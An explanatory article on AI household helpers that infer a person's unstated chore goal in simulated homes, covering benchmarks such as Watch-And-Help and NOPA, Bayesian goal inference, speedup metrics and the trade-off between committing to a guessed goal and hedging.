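# How a household helper acts when it is unsure of a person's goal

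## The task: helping with a chore whose goal is hidden

A household helper is a robot or program that works beside a person in a home. Most act on instructions, but researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence also study helpers that receive none. The person starts a chore without stating its goal, and the helper has to infer the goal from the person's movements early enough to be useful. An early guess leaves more time to help but may be wrong, and the wrong help can create more work for the person.

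Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a practical reason for wanting helpers like this, which is that instructing a robot is itself a burden. In user studies, people preferred robots that learn their habits by observation to robots that need constant direction. Patel and Chernova rank robots by how much they must act without knowing. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it, while a collaborating robot knows only the goal. At the top level, unprompted proactive assistance, the robot knows neither. Trials at that level with real people are expensive and carry some risk, so most of the experiments take place in simulated homes, usually with a program simulating the person.

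### The simulated apartment

The usual setting is VirtualHome, a simulator that Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) built on a video-game engine. It began with six furnished homes, each holding 357 objects on average, and a few animated human figures. A chore in VirtualHome is a short list of symbolic steps. To watch television, a figure walks to the television, switches it on, walks to the sofa, sits down and watches. Each step names an action and a numbered object, so two televisions are never confused. The simulator handles physical details such as how to grip a wet glass, so the helper only has to decide what to do.

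In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) extended the simulator so that two agents could act in the same home at the same time. At every step, each agent issues one command, such as "grab" with the number of an object. An agent can walk at most one metre per step, so farther objects take longer to reach. On average, an agent has 167 commands to choose from at each step. Agents don't need camera images, because the simulator also supplies the state of the home as a graph whose points are objects and whose links are relations such as "on" and "inside".

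*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a four-room apartment, which include a plate on a coffee table in the bedroom, another in the fridge and another on the coffee table in the living room. Setting a table for three there means collecting plates from three rooms, so a helper is worth having.

The program that plays the person is given a goal and plans towards it. It picks the next object to place using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and favours those that turn out well. A simpler planner then finds the actions. The program replans at every step, so it adapts when the helper moves something. In 2021 Puig and colleagues showed eight raters videos of this program and of real players doing the same chores, and asked them to rate how humanlike each figure's behaviour was on a five-point scale. The program averaged 3.38 and the people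 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant, though raters noticed that the program sometimes searched the rooms in an odd order. The program is a reasonable stand-in for a person doing a chore efficiently, but we can learn little from it about people who dawdle or change their minds.

### What a goal is, and how many there are

A goal specifies how many objects of each kind must be in each place. For example, "two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table" is a complete goal. Any two plates will do, and the objects can be placed in any order. The chore ends when everything in the goal is in place or after 250 steps, whichever comes first.

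In Watch-And-Help, the helper first sees a recording of the person doing the entire chore in one apartment. It then joins the person in a different apartment, where the objects are in different places, to reach the same goal. The destinations are easy to guess because each of the benchmark's five chores has a single place for its objects. For instance, groceries go into the fridge and tableware goes onto the dinner table.

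*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the recording. In its benchmark, Online Watch-And-Help, the person and the helper start together, and the helper must infer the goal while it helps. As the chore goes on, the helper gets better evidence about the goal but has less left to help with. The task is easier than the 2021 version in one respect, because both agents see the whole state of the home and the helper lacks only the goal. In 2021, an agent could see only objects that were in its own room and outside closed containers. The tests use 100 episodes in two apartments that were not in the training data.

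The goals come from five types of chore:

| Chore | What the person places | Goals | Open questions once the chore is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set table | One to three each of plates, forks and one kind of glass (water or wine), on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 | Which glass, how many, which table |
| Load dishwasher | Three to seven items from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 | Which items, how many |
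| Stock fridge | Three to seven items from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 | Which items, how many |
| Prepare meal | One to three each of salmon, apples and one sweet (cupcake or pudding), on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 | Which sweet, how many, which surface |
| Get snacks | One remote control, one condiment and one packet of chips, on the coffee table | 1 | None |

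That makes 661 goals, which Puig and colleagues say is ten to a hundred times more than earlier work used. The smaller totals come from multiplying the options. Setting a table allows three counts, two kinds of glass and two tables, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 goals. A meal allows 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

The 315 takes a little more work. Only the number of each kind matters, so a dishwasher load is a mixture. Write the items as a row of dots, and use three bars to separate the four kinds. Two forks, no plates, one water glass and no wine glasses then look like this: ● ● | | ● |. A load of n items is a row of n + 3 symbols, and the positions of the three bars determine the load completely. The number of loads of size n is therefore the number of ways to choose three positions out of n + 3. For three, four, five, six and seven items that gives

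20 + 35 + 56 + 84 + 120 = 315.

The fridge has four kinds of food and the same limits, hence the same number.

The helper does not know which objects the person needs, how many, or where they go, and mistakes about each have different consequences. A mistake about the number usually means one wasted trip or one missed chance to help. A mistake about the kind of object wastes the whole trip. A mistake about the place is worse, because it leaves an object the person needs where they do not want it, and somebody has to move it again.

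Under the 2023 rules, the helper also doesn't get the list of five chores, although a helper that trains on thousands of sample episodes can learn the pattern. Zhang and colleagues relaxed this in 2026. Their instructions to the helper's language model list the five chores and specify that all the objects go to one place. They also describe the home as only partly observable. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even though both use the name Online Watch-And-Help.

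### The decision problem

Suppose the person takes a plate from a kitchen cupboard. Stocking the fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks involve no plates, so if the person picks up only what the chore needs, 217 of the 661 goals remain. These are the 12 table settings and the 205 dishwasher loads that include at least one plate. The person then walks past the dishwasher towards the kitchen table, which leaves the 12 table settings. The coffee table is in the living room, further along the same route, so the person may be taking the plate to either table, and may be setting one, two or three places.

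Puig and colleagues treat this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which part of the situation is visible (here, the state of the home, s) and part is hidden (the person's goal, g). At each step, the helper sees s and the person's latest action, then chooses its own action, a.

What the helper has in place of the goal is a belief, b(g), which gives a probability to every goal the person may have. It changes by Bayes' rule. Written one step at a time, on the assumption that the person's next action depends only on the present state and the goal, the rule is

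new b(g) ∝ P(person's action | g, s) × old b(g),

where the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to one. A goal gains probability when it makes the person's action likely. While the route serves both tables equally well, walking along it teaches the helper nothing about the table. Now let the person turn slightly, in a way that has probability 0.9 if the plate is going to the kitchen table and 0.3 if it is going to the coffee table. If the two tables were equally probable before, the kitchen table now has 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

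A belief over all 661 goals takes a lot of computation to update exactly, because computing each probability on the right-hand side requires a plan for how the person would pursue that goal. Practical helpers instead store a small set of candidate goals, called particles.

The helper's reward at each step is the probability, under its belief, that the home now satisfies the goal, minus the cost c(a) of its own action:

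R(s, a) = Σ b(g) · 1[s satisfies g] − c(a).

The sum runs over all goals, and the bracketed term is one if the present state satisfies g and zero otherwise. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less, which favours finishing early. The reward depends on the helper's belief about the goal, so if the helper is confident in the wrong goal, useless work gets a high score and nothing in the formula reveals the error. The helper can correct its belief only by observing what the person does next.

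### Measuring help

The standard measure is speedup. Let T_alone be the number of steps the person needs alone, and T_helped the number needed with the helper present. Then

speedup = T_alone / T_helped − 1.

If a chore takes 60 steps alone and 40 with help, the speedup is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5. Halving the steps gives a speedup of 1, and leaving them unchanged gives 0. If the helper gets in the way and the chore takes 75 steps, the speedup is 60/75 − 1 = −0.2.

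In 2023, Puig and colleagues estimated the largest possible speedup by telling a helper the true goal. The average was 1.29, which means the chores were finished a little more than twice as fast. A helper that Zhang and colleagues ran on random goals had an average speedup of −2.2 percent, or −0.022 on the same scale. They also tested helpers with twelve human players on four chores. When a small language model with no special training for the job guessed the goals, the players took an average of 58 steps on one of the chores, compared with 47 alone. Zhang and colleagues report this as a speedup of −18.5 percent (the step counts are rounded).

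Average speedup overstates the benefit of a helper whose results vary, and a positive average can hide a good deal of wrong help. The same language model slowed the players down on two of the four chores and still averaged a speedup of 2.6 percent. The average steps for the four chores total 276 with the helper and 278 without it, a saving of less than one percent. The measure is lopsided because halving the time a chore takes scores +1.0, while doubling it scores only −0.5.

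Speedup also ignores the helper's own effort and any objects the helper leaves lying about. It compares only the time spent on a single chore with and without the helper. Patel and Chernova compare what happens when the robot is present with what the person would have done in its absence. They count changes in the value of the goals the person completes as well as changes in effort, including the extra work of undoing and redoing after a wrong action.

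### What an unsure helper can do

In the example of the person with the plate, suppose the helper is next to the forks and believes with probability 0.75 that the kitchen table is the right one. Putting a fork on the kitchen table saves the person 10 steps if that is the right table and adds 20 if it is the wrong one. Handing the fork to the person saves 6 steps in either case.

A helper that commits to its best guess acts as if that guess were certain. It compares 10 steps with 6 and puts the fork on the kitchen table. Early helpers worked this way, and a wrong guess could lead them to undo what the person had just done.

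A helper that hedges averages each action's value over the goals that are still plausible, weighted by their probabilities. Putting the fork on the kitchen table is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 steps on average, so handing it over is better. With these numbers, once the probability that the kitchen table is the goal reaches about 0.87, the hedging helper puts the fork there, as the committing helper does.

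Handing over a fork is a goal-robust subtask, meaning one that is useful under all or most of the remaining goals. All twelve table settings need at least one fork, but only eight need a second and four need a third, so handing over another fork is less safe each time. A helper that hedges often chooses goal-robust subtasks. Puig and colleagues illustrate their 2023 helper with a similar scene. The person has picked up two forks, but the helper is still unsure which table they are for, so it brings two plates to the person instead of guessing where to put them.

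The helper can also wait. Two more steps may show which table the person is heading for, and standing still does no damage as long as the helper is out of the way, but it does lose time. Patel and Chernova object that robots that infer goals assist only after their belief has concentrated on one goal, which can leave no time to act when there are many possible goals.

The helper can also ask the person about the goal. Online Watch-And-Help doesn't allow for this, since the helper observes only the home and the person's actions. Other experiments in VirtualHome allow conversation. In the simulations of *GOMA* (2024), a study of assistants that communicate with the person they are helping, the simulated person requests help with part of the goal and answers the assistant's questions. Asking could immediately resolve the uncertainty about the two tables, but it takes some of the person's attention.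 Twelve human participants also tried the assistants in that study and rated them on four things, including whether the assistant communicated more than necessary.

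## Acting on one guessed goal, and what a wrong guess costs

When a helper cannot ask, and the chore would be finished before waiting paid off, the simplest option is to pick one goal and plan as if the person had stated it. Papers usually call this helping with the inferred goal, but the phrase covers at least four policies, which differ in how the helper responds when new evidence contradicts its guess.

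### Four ways to use a single guess

A helper can choose a goal at the start and keep it until the chore ends. It can instead act at each step on the goal that is most probable at the time. It can pick a goal at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so that it picks a goal with probability 0.75 three times in four. Or it can wait to act until its belief meets some rule, such as one goal reaching a probability of 0.9, and treat that goal as certain from then on.

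In the earlier example, the person with the plate may be heading for the kitchen table or for the coffee table in the living room. The probabilities here are invented, and the last four columns show which table each kind of helper works towards.

| What the person does | Probability of kitchen table | Fixed at the start | Most probable now | Drawn at random | Locked in at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
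| Takes a plate from the cupboard | 0.55 | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen, 55% of the time | Neither yet |
| Steps towards the living room | 0.45 | Kitchen | Coffee | Kitchen, 45% of the time | Neither yet |
| Turns towards the kitchen table | 0.75 | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen, 75% of the time | Neither yet |
| Stops beside the kitchen table | 0.92 | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen, 92% of the time | Kitchen |
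| Carries the plate on into the living room | 0.05 | Kitchen | Coffee | Kitchen, 5% of the time | Kitchen |

By the last row, the helper with a fixed goal and the helper that locked in its guess are both laying forks on the wrong table. The first has ignored all the evidence since the cupboard. The second used the evidence well for three rows, then permanently committed to a wrong guess because of one misleading pause.

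The helper that follows the most probable goal recovers at once, but the same rule also made it switch tables in the second row, where the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45. A helper that takes three steps toward one table and then turns back has wasted six steps by the time it returns to where it started. This can happen repeatedly while two goals stay close in probability.

A helper that draws its goal at random can switch even when nothing has happened. If the belief stays at 0.75 and the helper draws afresh at every step, two draws in a row disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Keeping each draw for a while stops the jitter, but for that while the helper has a fixed goal. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote the general policy of a helper in a form that amounts to such a draw:

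P(helper's action a) = Σ P(a | s, g) · b(g).

For each goal g, the formula takes the action that suits g and gives it the probability of g. This differs from hedging, because it averages over actions and never compares their values. In the earlier example, placing the fork saves more steps than handing it over if the helper knows the right table. Every single-goal plan therefore places the fork, and a helper that follows the formula never hands it over, however unsure it is. (For their household experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a planner that does score subtasks across several goals.)

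Lock-in is common in research on joystick-controlled robot arms. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani et al., 2015) describes systems that predict the person's most likely goal and take over once confidence in that prediction is high.

In a 2023 study, Puig and colleagues compared their own helper, which keeps several candidate goals, with one that plans for the most probable goal. The second helper takes its top goal afresh from a neural network at every step, so each guess binds it for only one step. Their own helper gave a higher speedup, and the gap widened when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and guessed less accurately. We can learn from this result how much a helper loses by re-guessing, but little about how much it loses by sticking to a wrong goal. Another helper in the study did stick to its goal, but it had drawn that goal at random before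 the person moved. No helper in the study watched for a while, made an informed guess and then kept it.

The re-guessing helper could also mistake its own actions for evidence of the person's goal. The network compares the state of the home at the start with its state now, but doesn't track who moved what. If the helper has put a plate on the wrong table, the plate's position could count as evidence that the person wants it there.

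### From a recording to a plan: the 2021 helper

The helper that Puig and colleagues built for Watch-And-Help in 2021 fixes its goal at the start, but it has already seen a recording of the whole chore, which is much better evidence than a first glance.

One neural network summarises the visible objects at each moment of the recording, a second processes the summaries in order, and the program averages the results over time. Thirty classifiers each use that average to predict how many times one condition, such as "plate on the dinner table" or "apple in the fridge", should hold. The thirty counts together are the guessed goal. The networks learned from recordings labelled with the true goals, including 5,303 made for this purpose.

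The helper can never guess a wish outside the thirty conditions, such as wanting plates on the balcony, because it has no classifier for it. Patel and Chernova similarly object that goal inference relies on the designer to supply the possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, instead of having the robot learn them.

On combinations of placements that had not occurred in training, 85% of the placements the network guessed were ones the person wanted (a precision of 0.85), and the guesses included 96% of all wanted placements (a recall of 0.96). When the network saw only the last moment of the recording, precision fell to 0.79 and recall to 0.75. A final scene shows a fork on the table but not whether the person put it there. When the network received the person's actions as input, both figures rose to 0.99.

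The list of counts then goes to a planner that is nearly a copy of the two-level program that plays the person. Since the helper can't see the whole home, it keeps probabilities for where each object may be, starting with every place equally likely. At each step it samples one arrangement of the home that fits what it has seen, and the tree search uses that arrangement to pick a subtask, such as putting plate 12 on table 31. A second search works backwards from the finished subtask to an action the helper can take now, such as walking towards the plate. The helper takes that one action and plans again.

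This helper replans at every step, but it never changes the goal it guessed from the recording. If the person has already put out a plate, the next plan omits that plate but still serves the same goal. A person who takes a wine glass back out of the dishwasher gives strong evidence that the glass doesn't belong there, but the helper can't use it. For this reason, Puig and colleagues called in 2021 for helpers that revise their guess after such a correction. Online Watch-And-Help followed two years later.

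### How well it did

Puig and colleagues ran each of 100 test chores five times, in apartments the helper had not trained in. They gave the same planner the true goal, the goal guessed from the recording, or a random one.

The helper given the true goal performed best of the three. Knowing the goal also let it predict which subtask the person would take next and drop that subtask from its own list. The gap between it and the helper that guessed the goal therefore reflects the latter's poorer coordination as well as its wrong guesses.

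The planner still helped effectively when it worked from guessed goals. So did a second helper, which used a policy learned by trial and error instead of tree search. The second helper always received the true goal during training, so it had no practice coping with a wrong one.

With random goals, the planner did harm, often by undoing what the person had just finished. Its goal conflicted with the person's in 40 percent of episodes, and in 65 percent for two of the five chores, one of which was putting away groceries. A helper that chose its actions at random had no significant effect on the person. A good planner with the wrong goal does more harm because it efficiently carries a glass all the way to the wrong place, which a program acting at random seldom does.

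A second set of 100 tests combined two chores in one goal, such as stocking the fridge and washing the dishes. The network had been trained on single chores and performed poorly, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.64. The person finished 95.4 percent of these double chores within the 250-step limit when working alone, but 88.6 percent with the helper. The helper made the chores faster on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but about two and a half times as many were left unfinished.

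Puig and colleagues then replaced the simulated person with human players. To measure how long the chores took without help, they first had six people do 30 of them, with two people doing each chore separately. Twelve others did the same chores in 90 trials, each time with one of three helpers: the planner with guessed goals, the partly learned helper, or the planner with random goals. The players knew the exact goal and were told to finish as fast as possible. After each trial they rated how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and the ratings agreed with the measurements.

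The result for the random-goal helper did change. Real players working with it finished more of their chores than the program did, and their combined score for success and speed was significantly higher (p = 0.03). In one trial, the person wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, but the helper's goal was to put it in the dishwasher. The program that plays the person would keep fetching the glass back and losing it again until time ran out. The human player placed everything else first and returned to the glass at the end.

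This worked partly because a chore in the benchmark ends as soon as everything is in place. In a real kitchen, the helper would presumably come back for the glass. But using a simulated person makes some of the damage from a wrong goal look worse than it would be, since real people notice a conflict and work around it.

### What a wrong guess costs

A wrong guess does the least harm when it wastes only the helper's time. If the person is stocking the fridge and the helper spends twenty steps taking a fork to the dishwasher, the person is no worse off than if they were working alone. Speedup stays at zero, so the missing help shows up only in a comparison with the score of a helper that knows the goal.

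A helper can also move things away from where the person will look for them. In the slides for the 2021 study by Puig and colleagues, a person who wants apples for the fridge goes back to a cabinet for one that the helper has already taken. The speedup accounts for this wasted walk, but only in experiments where the person can't see the whole home. In the 2023 version both agents see everything, so an object may end up farther away but the person never has to search for it. The person can waste a walk even when the helper guesses correctly, because an apple on its way to the right fridge is also missing from the cabinet. A helper can also shorten the person's search. When one opened a cabinet and revealed a bottle of wine, the person who was looking for wine walked straight to it.

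Undoing finished work wastes more effort, because the person has to do the same subtask twice. The standard example is a wine glass that goes from the table to the dishwasher and back. Speedup accounts for the extra steps only up to the limit of 250, where counting stops even if the two agents would have continued forever.

A wrong guess can also put the helper in the person's way. A helper that has wrongly concluded that the dishwasher matters may stand in front of it while the person tries to reach the cupboard beside it. The 2021 planner chose what to fetch without planning routes around the person, so it sometimes got in the way even when its goal was right. The helper and the person might also reach for the same fork. Speedup reflects the steps wasted in such collisions but not the person's annoyance.

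Some steps can't be reversed. In Online Watch-And-Help, salmon may belong in the fridge or on the stove. If the helper wrongly guesses the stove, somebody can carry the fish back. On a real stove that is switched on, the salmon would cook, and moving it to the fridge wouldn't undo that. The chores in these benchmarks consist almost entirely of placing objects, which can be moved again, so the speedup figures provide no evidence about irreversible mistakes. If a mistake did put the goal out of reach, it would count as 250 steps, the same as a long but reversible conflict over a glass.

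This ceiling makes the lopsidedness of average speedup worse. Suppose every chore takes 100 steps alone. When the helper guesses right, the chore takes 60 steps, and when it guesses wrong, the two agents undo each other's work until the limit. The speedups are

100/60 − 1 = 0.67 and 100/250 − 1 = −0.60.

If the helper guesses the goal correctly half the time, its average speedup is slightly positive, at 0.03. But the person now spends an average of 155 steps per chore, and half the chores remain unfinished.

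In 2021 Puig and colleagues also reported a score that would have shown this. A chore finished in T steps scores 1 − 0.004 × T, and a failure scores −1. On these chores, the person alone would score 0.60. The helper would score 0.76 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.12. The 2023 and 2026 studies measure help only by speedup.

Like speedup, the 2021 score does not measure clutter. In 2023, a version of the helper that did not put back objects it turned out not to need made 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes to the home, with almost no loss of speedup.

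### What speaks for committing

A helper that guesses one goal has to make only one plan at a time. The program that plays the person has the same design as the 2021 helper and replans in 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough for live use. The 2023 helper keeps twenty candidate goals, and making a new plan for each in turn would take about a second at every step. A single guess also reduces computation in language models. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to propose only one goal at a time, it used about a third less computation than the version that proposed several. Its speedup was 10.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the other version, so a single guess still gave more than half the benefit. That model, too, could change its guess during the chore.

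Sticking to one guessed goal also makes the helper's behavior steadier. In a simple grid world, two large language models gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing and the helper never picked anything up. A helper that sticks to one goal at least finishes what it starts, and a person who sees it carry three forks to the kitchen table can plan around that, as the player with the wine glass did.

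There is some evidence that people value this sort of restraint. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues had ten people steer a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. One method predicted the most likely object and began to assist only when the hand came within a set distance of a target. The other assisted from the start, pushing the arm towards all three objects in proportion to their probabilities. Assisting from the start was faster and needed less joystick movement, but people felt more in control when the robot waited. They also slightly preferred the method that waited, though with ten participants that difference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the faster system had "a mind of its own". Sharing control of one arm is a closer partnership than sharing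 a kitchen, so the result may only partly apply to a household helper.

When the guess is right, a helper that commits to it does exactly what it would have done if the person had stated the goal, while a helper that hedges may settle for something less useful. In the example with the fork, the cautious helper saves 6 steps instead of 10 whenever the best guess is correct.

How sure a helper should be before it commits depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the guessed table is right, and let C be the number of steps that a wrong placement adds. Placing the fork beats handing it over when 10p − C(1 − p) is greater than 6, which means

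p > (6 + C) / (10 + C).

With C = 20, as before, the threshold is 0.87. If the person can easily reach the misplaced fork and C is only 5, the threshold falls to 0.73. If a mistake wastes 200 steps, it rises to 0.98, and for salmon on a hot stove it is close to 1.

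## Keeping many candidate goals in play with particles

A helper can use thresholds like these only if it can estimate p. NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), a helper that Puig and colleagues built in 2023, keeps at most twenty particles, each a candidate goal stored with a plan for how the person would pursue it. It estimates the probability of a placement as the share of particles that include that placement.

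NOPA combines two older methods. The first uses a trained network to predict a likely goal directly from what has changed in the home, which is fast but often fails in unfamiliar situations. The second, inverse planning, computes how a sensible person would reach a candidate goal and compares that plan with what the person did. It can handle new situations better, but it is slow when there are hundreds of goals to plan for. NOPA uses the network to choose which goals to plan for, and inverse planning to remove those that don't fit the person's actions.

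### From proposals to particles

The network first draws twenty goals at random, so a goal to which it gives a high probability can be drawn several times. It compares the home's first state with its current one using a table that lists 136 kinds of placement, such as "plate on the kitchen table", and how much the count of each has changed.

For each of the twenty goals, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. The planner's search is partly random, so two copies of the same goal can lead to different plans, such as fetching the forks first or fetching the plates first. Puig and colleagues can make the predicted person more or less rational by changing how many sequences the search simulates and how far ahead it looks.

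Whenever the person acts, the helper keeps the particles whose plans contain that action and drops the rest. The published method does not check whether the action comes at the predicted step, so the helper keeps a particle even if the person does two of its predicted actions in reverse order.

The helper doesn't replace dropped particles until none are left or 15 steps have passed. It then draws twenty new goals from the network and plans for each, which takes about a second. In the steps between redraws, it only makes a quick comparison with the plans it already has.

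The network uses only the first and current states because it was trained on episodes in which the person worked alone, bringing plates and forks to the table one trip at a time. When a helper joins in, objects move in two rooms at once, and the sequence of changes may not resemble anything in the training data. A half-set table looks much the same whoever set it, so comparing two states generalizes better to episodes with a helper.

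The drawback is that the network gets no information about the person's route. If the person opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it again, the home is back as it was, so the network can't detect the visit. The stored plans make up for this until the next redraw, because the helper checks them against every action. After that, the helper may get proposals for dishwasher goals it has already rejected, because the network has no record that the person walked past the dishwasher.

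### One step in the plate scene

Suppose the person has just taken a plate from the kitchen cupboard and the helper has drawn twenty candidate goals. The person then walks past the dishwasher toward the two tables. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate goal | Particles before the step | Particles after it |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table, one place | 2 | 2 |
| Kitchen table, two places | 3 | 3 |
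| Kitchen table, three places | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee table, one place | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee table, two places | 2 | 2 |
| Dishwasher loads that include a plate | 8 | 2 |
| Salmon and apples in the fridge | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Six of the dishwasher plans put the plate in at once, so they don't contain the step. The other two contain it because they first collect a glass from the kitchen table. The fridge goals were already poor proposals, and neither of their plans passes.

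The helper now recounts. The probability of a placement is the number of surviving particles that include it, divided by the number of survivors:

| Placement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one plate on the kitchen table | 7/20 = 0.35 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| At least two plates on the kitchen table | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Three plates on the kitchen table | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
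| At least one plate on the coffee table | 3/20 = 0.15 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| At least one plate in the dishwasher | 8/20 = 0.40 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The count also includes intermediate placements, such as a fork in the person's hand, and the helper's planner uses them when it searches for a useful action.

The helper can estimate how likely the step was from its particles, without being told. A quarter of the dishwasher particles passed the test, so the estimate is that a person loading the dishwasher would take that step a quarter of the time. Bayes' rule with that figure gives the same 0.17. Dropping the particles that fail is therefore a valid way to apply Bayes' rule if there are many particles for every goal, and the probabilities come from the planner's randomness.

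The probability estimates are rough when there are few particles. Suppose the person continues into the living room, and only the three coffee-table particles survive. A second plate on the coffee table now has a probability of 2/3, and a third plate has probability zero because none of the twenty draws was a three-place setting there. If only one particle survives, everything in its goal has probability 1, and the helper behaves as if it had committed to that goal.

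Puig and colleagues trace a run in which the person sets the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped goals involving apples and salmon, which were nearby but not in the dishwasher. When the person grabbed a fork at step 8, the helper became confident that the chore was setting a table for at least one person. The walk to the kitchen table at step 10 showed where the settings would go, and the number of settings became clear last.

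### Hard rejection and soft weighting

Inverse planning can also lower a goal's probability without deleting it. The helper gives each action a probability under each goal, higher the better the action serves that goal, and puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule. A common choice is the Boltzmann formula, which Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use in this form:

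P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the estimated length of the shortest route from state s to goal g that begins with action a, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Actions that begin longer routes get lower probabilities, but never zero. β sets how strongly the person favors shorter routes. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at high values the person almost always takes the best one.

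To compare the two rules, suppose the person is setting the kitchen table and is ten steps from each table, with the tables in opposite directions. Fifteen particles have the kitchen table as their goal and five have the coffee table. The person can step towards the kitchen table, step towards the coffee table or stand still. If the goal is the kitchen table, these actions bring the total to 10, 12 and 11 steps, counting standing still as one step. With β = 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

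The person now takes one step the wrong way, perhaps to glance at a clock in the living room. That step has probability 0.09 under the true goal and 0.67 under the wrong one, so the probability of the kitchen table becomes

(0.75 × 0.09) / (0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.67) = 0.29.

| What the person does | Kitchen table, hard rejection | Kitchen table, soft weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the point between the tables | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
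| Steps towards the coffee table | 0/5 = 0 | 0.29 |
| Steps back | 0, or a redraw | 0.75 |
| Steps towards the kitchen table | 0, or as redrawn | 0.96 |

Under soft weighting, the step back exactly cancels the odd step. Under hard rejection, only five particles remain, all with the wrong goal. If none of their plans includes a walk back, they fail too, and the helper immediately draws twenty new goals. But a person setting the coffee table has to return to the kitchen for forks. Particles whose 15-step plans include this trip pass the test, and the true goal is then missing until the next scheduled redraw. The four chores that Zhang and colleagues timed took players working alone about 70 steps each, so 15 steps is about a fifth of a chore.

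An action that matches no plan does less harm than one that happens to match a wrong goal, because it makes the helper draw new candidate goals.

With soft weighting, a higher β makes an odd step count more heavily against a goal. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried values from 1/4 to 4 and found that 1 best matched the guesses of people watching the same behaviour. In the example above, a β of 4 would lower the kitchen table to 0.001 after the odd step, which is close to deleting it. A β of 1/4 would lower it only to 0.65, but the helper would also learn slowly from informative steps.

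The 2024 study builds on sequential inverse plan search, which *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced with a different source of error. In the 2020 version, the person makes mistakes while planning but follows the plan faithfully. Each round of planning has a random limit on its length, and the search sometimes explores an unpromising branch. The chance of exploring a branch is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the estimated total cost of a plan through that branch and γ sets how random the search is. The person acts on this partial plan, then plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

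This matters when mistakes come in a row. Suppose the person walks ten steps towards the living room to fetch forks that are really in the kitchen. One bad plan would explain all ten steps, but the Boltzmann formula counts them as ten separate slips. With β = 1, together they divide the odds of the kitchen table against the coffee table by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

Boltzmann noise can also make wasted moves seem too likely. In one of the 2020 tests, an agent in a maze picked up a key, then turned back for a second key that it needed to reach a blue gem. A method with Boltzmann noise still gave a yellow gem high probability after the agent turned back, because it treats undoing an earlier move as fairly likely. Sequential inverse plan search switched to the blue gem, as human observers did. Over ten trajectories, six of them with poor or failed plans, its probabilities correlated at 0.89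 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

Sequential inverse plan search gives each particle a weight, which falls when the particle's predicted state differs from what the observer sees. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies high-weight particles and discards low-weight ones, so it too can lose the true goal. It then proposes a new goal close to the current state of the world for some of the remaining particles, and a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong for others. A discarded goal can return this way when later actions fit it.

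The main argument for hard rejection is that it takes little computation. The Boltzmann formula needs a cost estimate for every available action under every candidate goal. With twenty goals and the 167 commands an agent typically has in VirtualHome, that is 3,340 estimates per step. The 2020 method avoids this but still has to plan for its particles. On a task with 20 possible goals, it took 375 seconds to start and 6.6 seconds for each further step. These times are only loosely comparable with NOPA's one second per redraw because the tasks and computers differ, but a six-minute startup is too long to help someone who is already carrying a plate.

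### Goals that never come up

A goal that the network never draws has zero probability, however well it explains what the person is doing. Redrawing can add the goal, but only if it resembles something in the training episodes. If a person is packing a picnic, which is not one of the five chores, the helper's plans will keep failing, and each time it will draw twenty more goals from the same network, because the algorithm has no way to detect that none of them fit.

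The 2020 version of sequential inverse plan search had a stricter form of this limit, since it chose from a fixed list of 3 to 20 goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed the list in 2024. They tested the new version on a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word and an observer tries to guess the word early. At every step, the program proposes new words that would complete the letters stacked so far. If "i" is on top of "n" and "k", it may propose "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because a player spelling it would need the "p" free.

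The program also corrects for bias in its own proposals. If it proposes "pink" four times as often as the word's prior probability warrants, it gives each copy a quarter of the weight. NOPA instead counts each surviving particle equally, so any bias in the network's proposals remains in the belief until the person's actions remove it.

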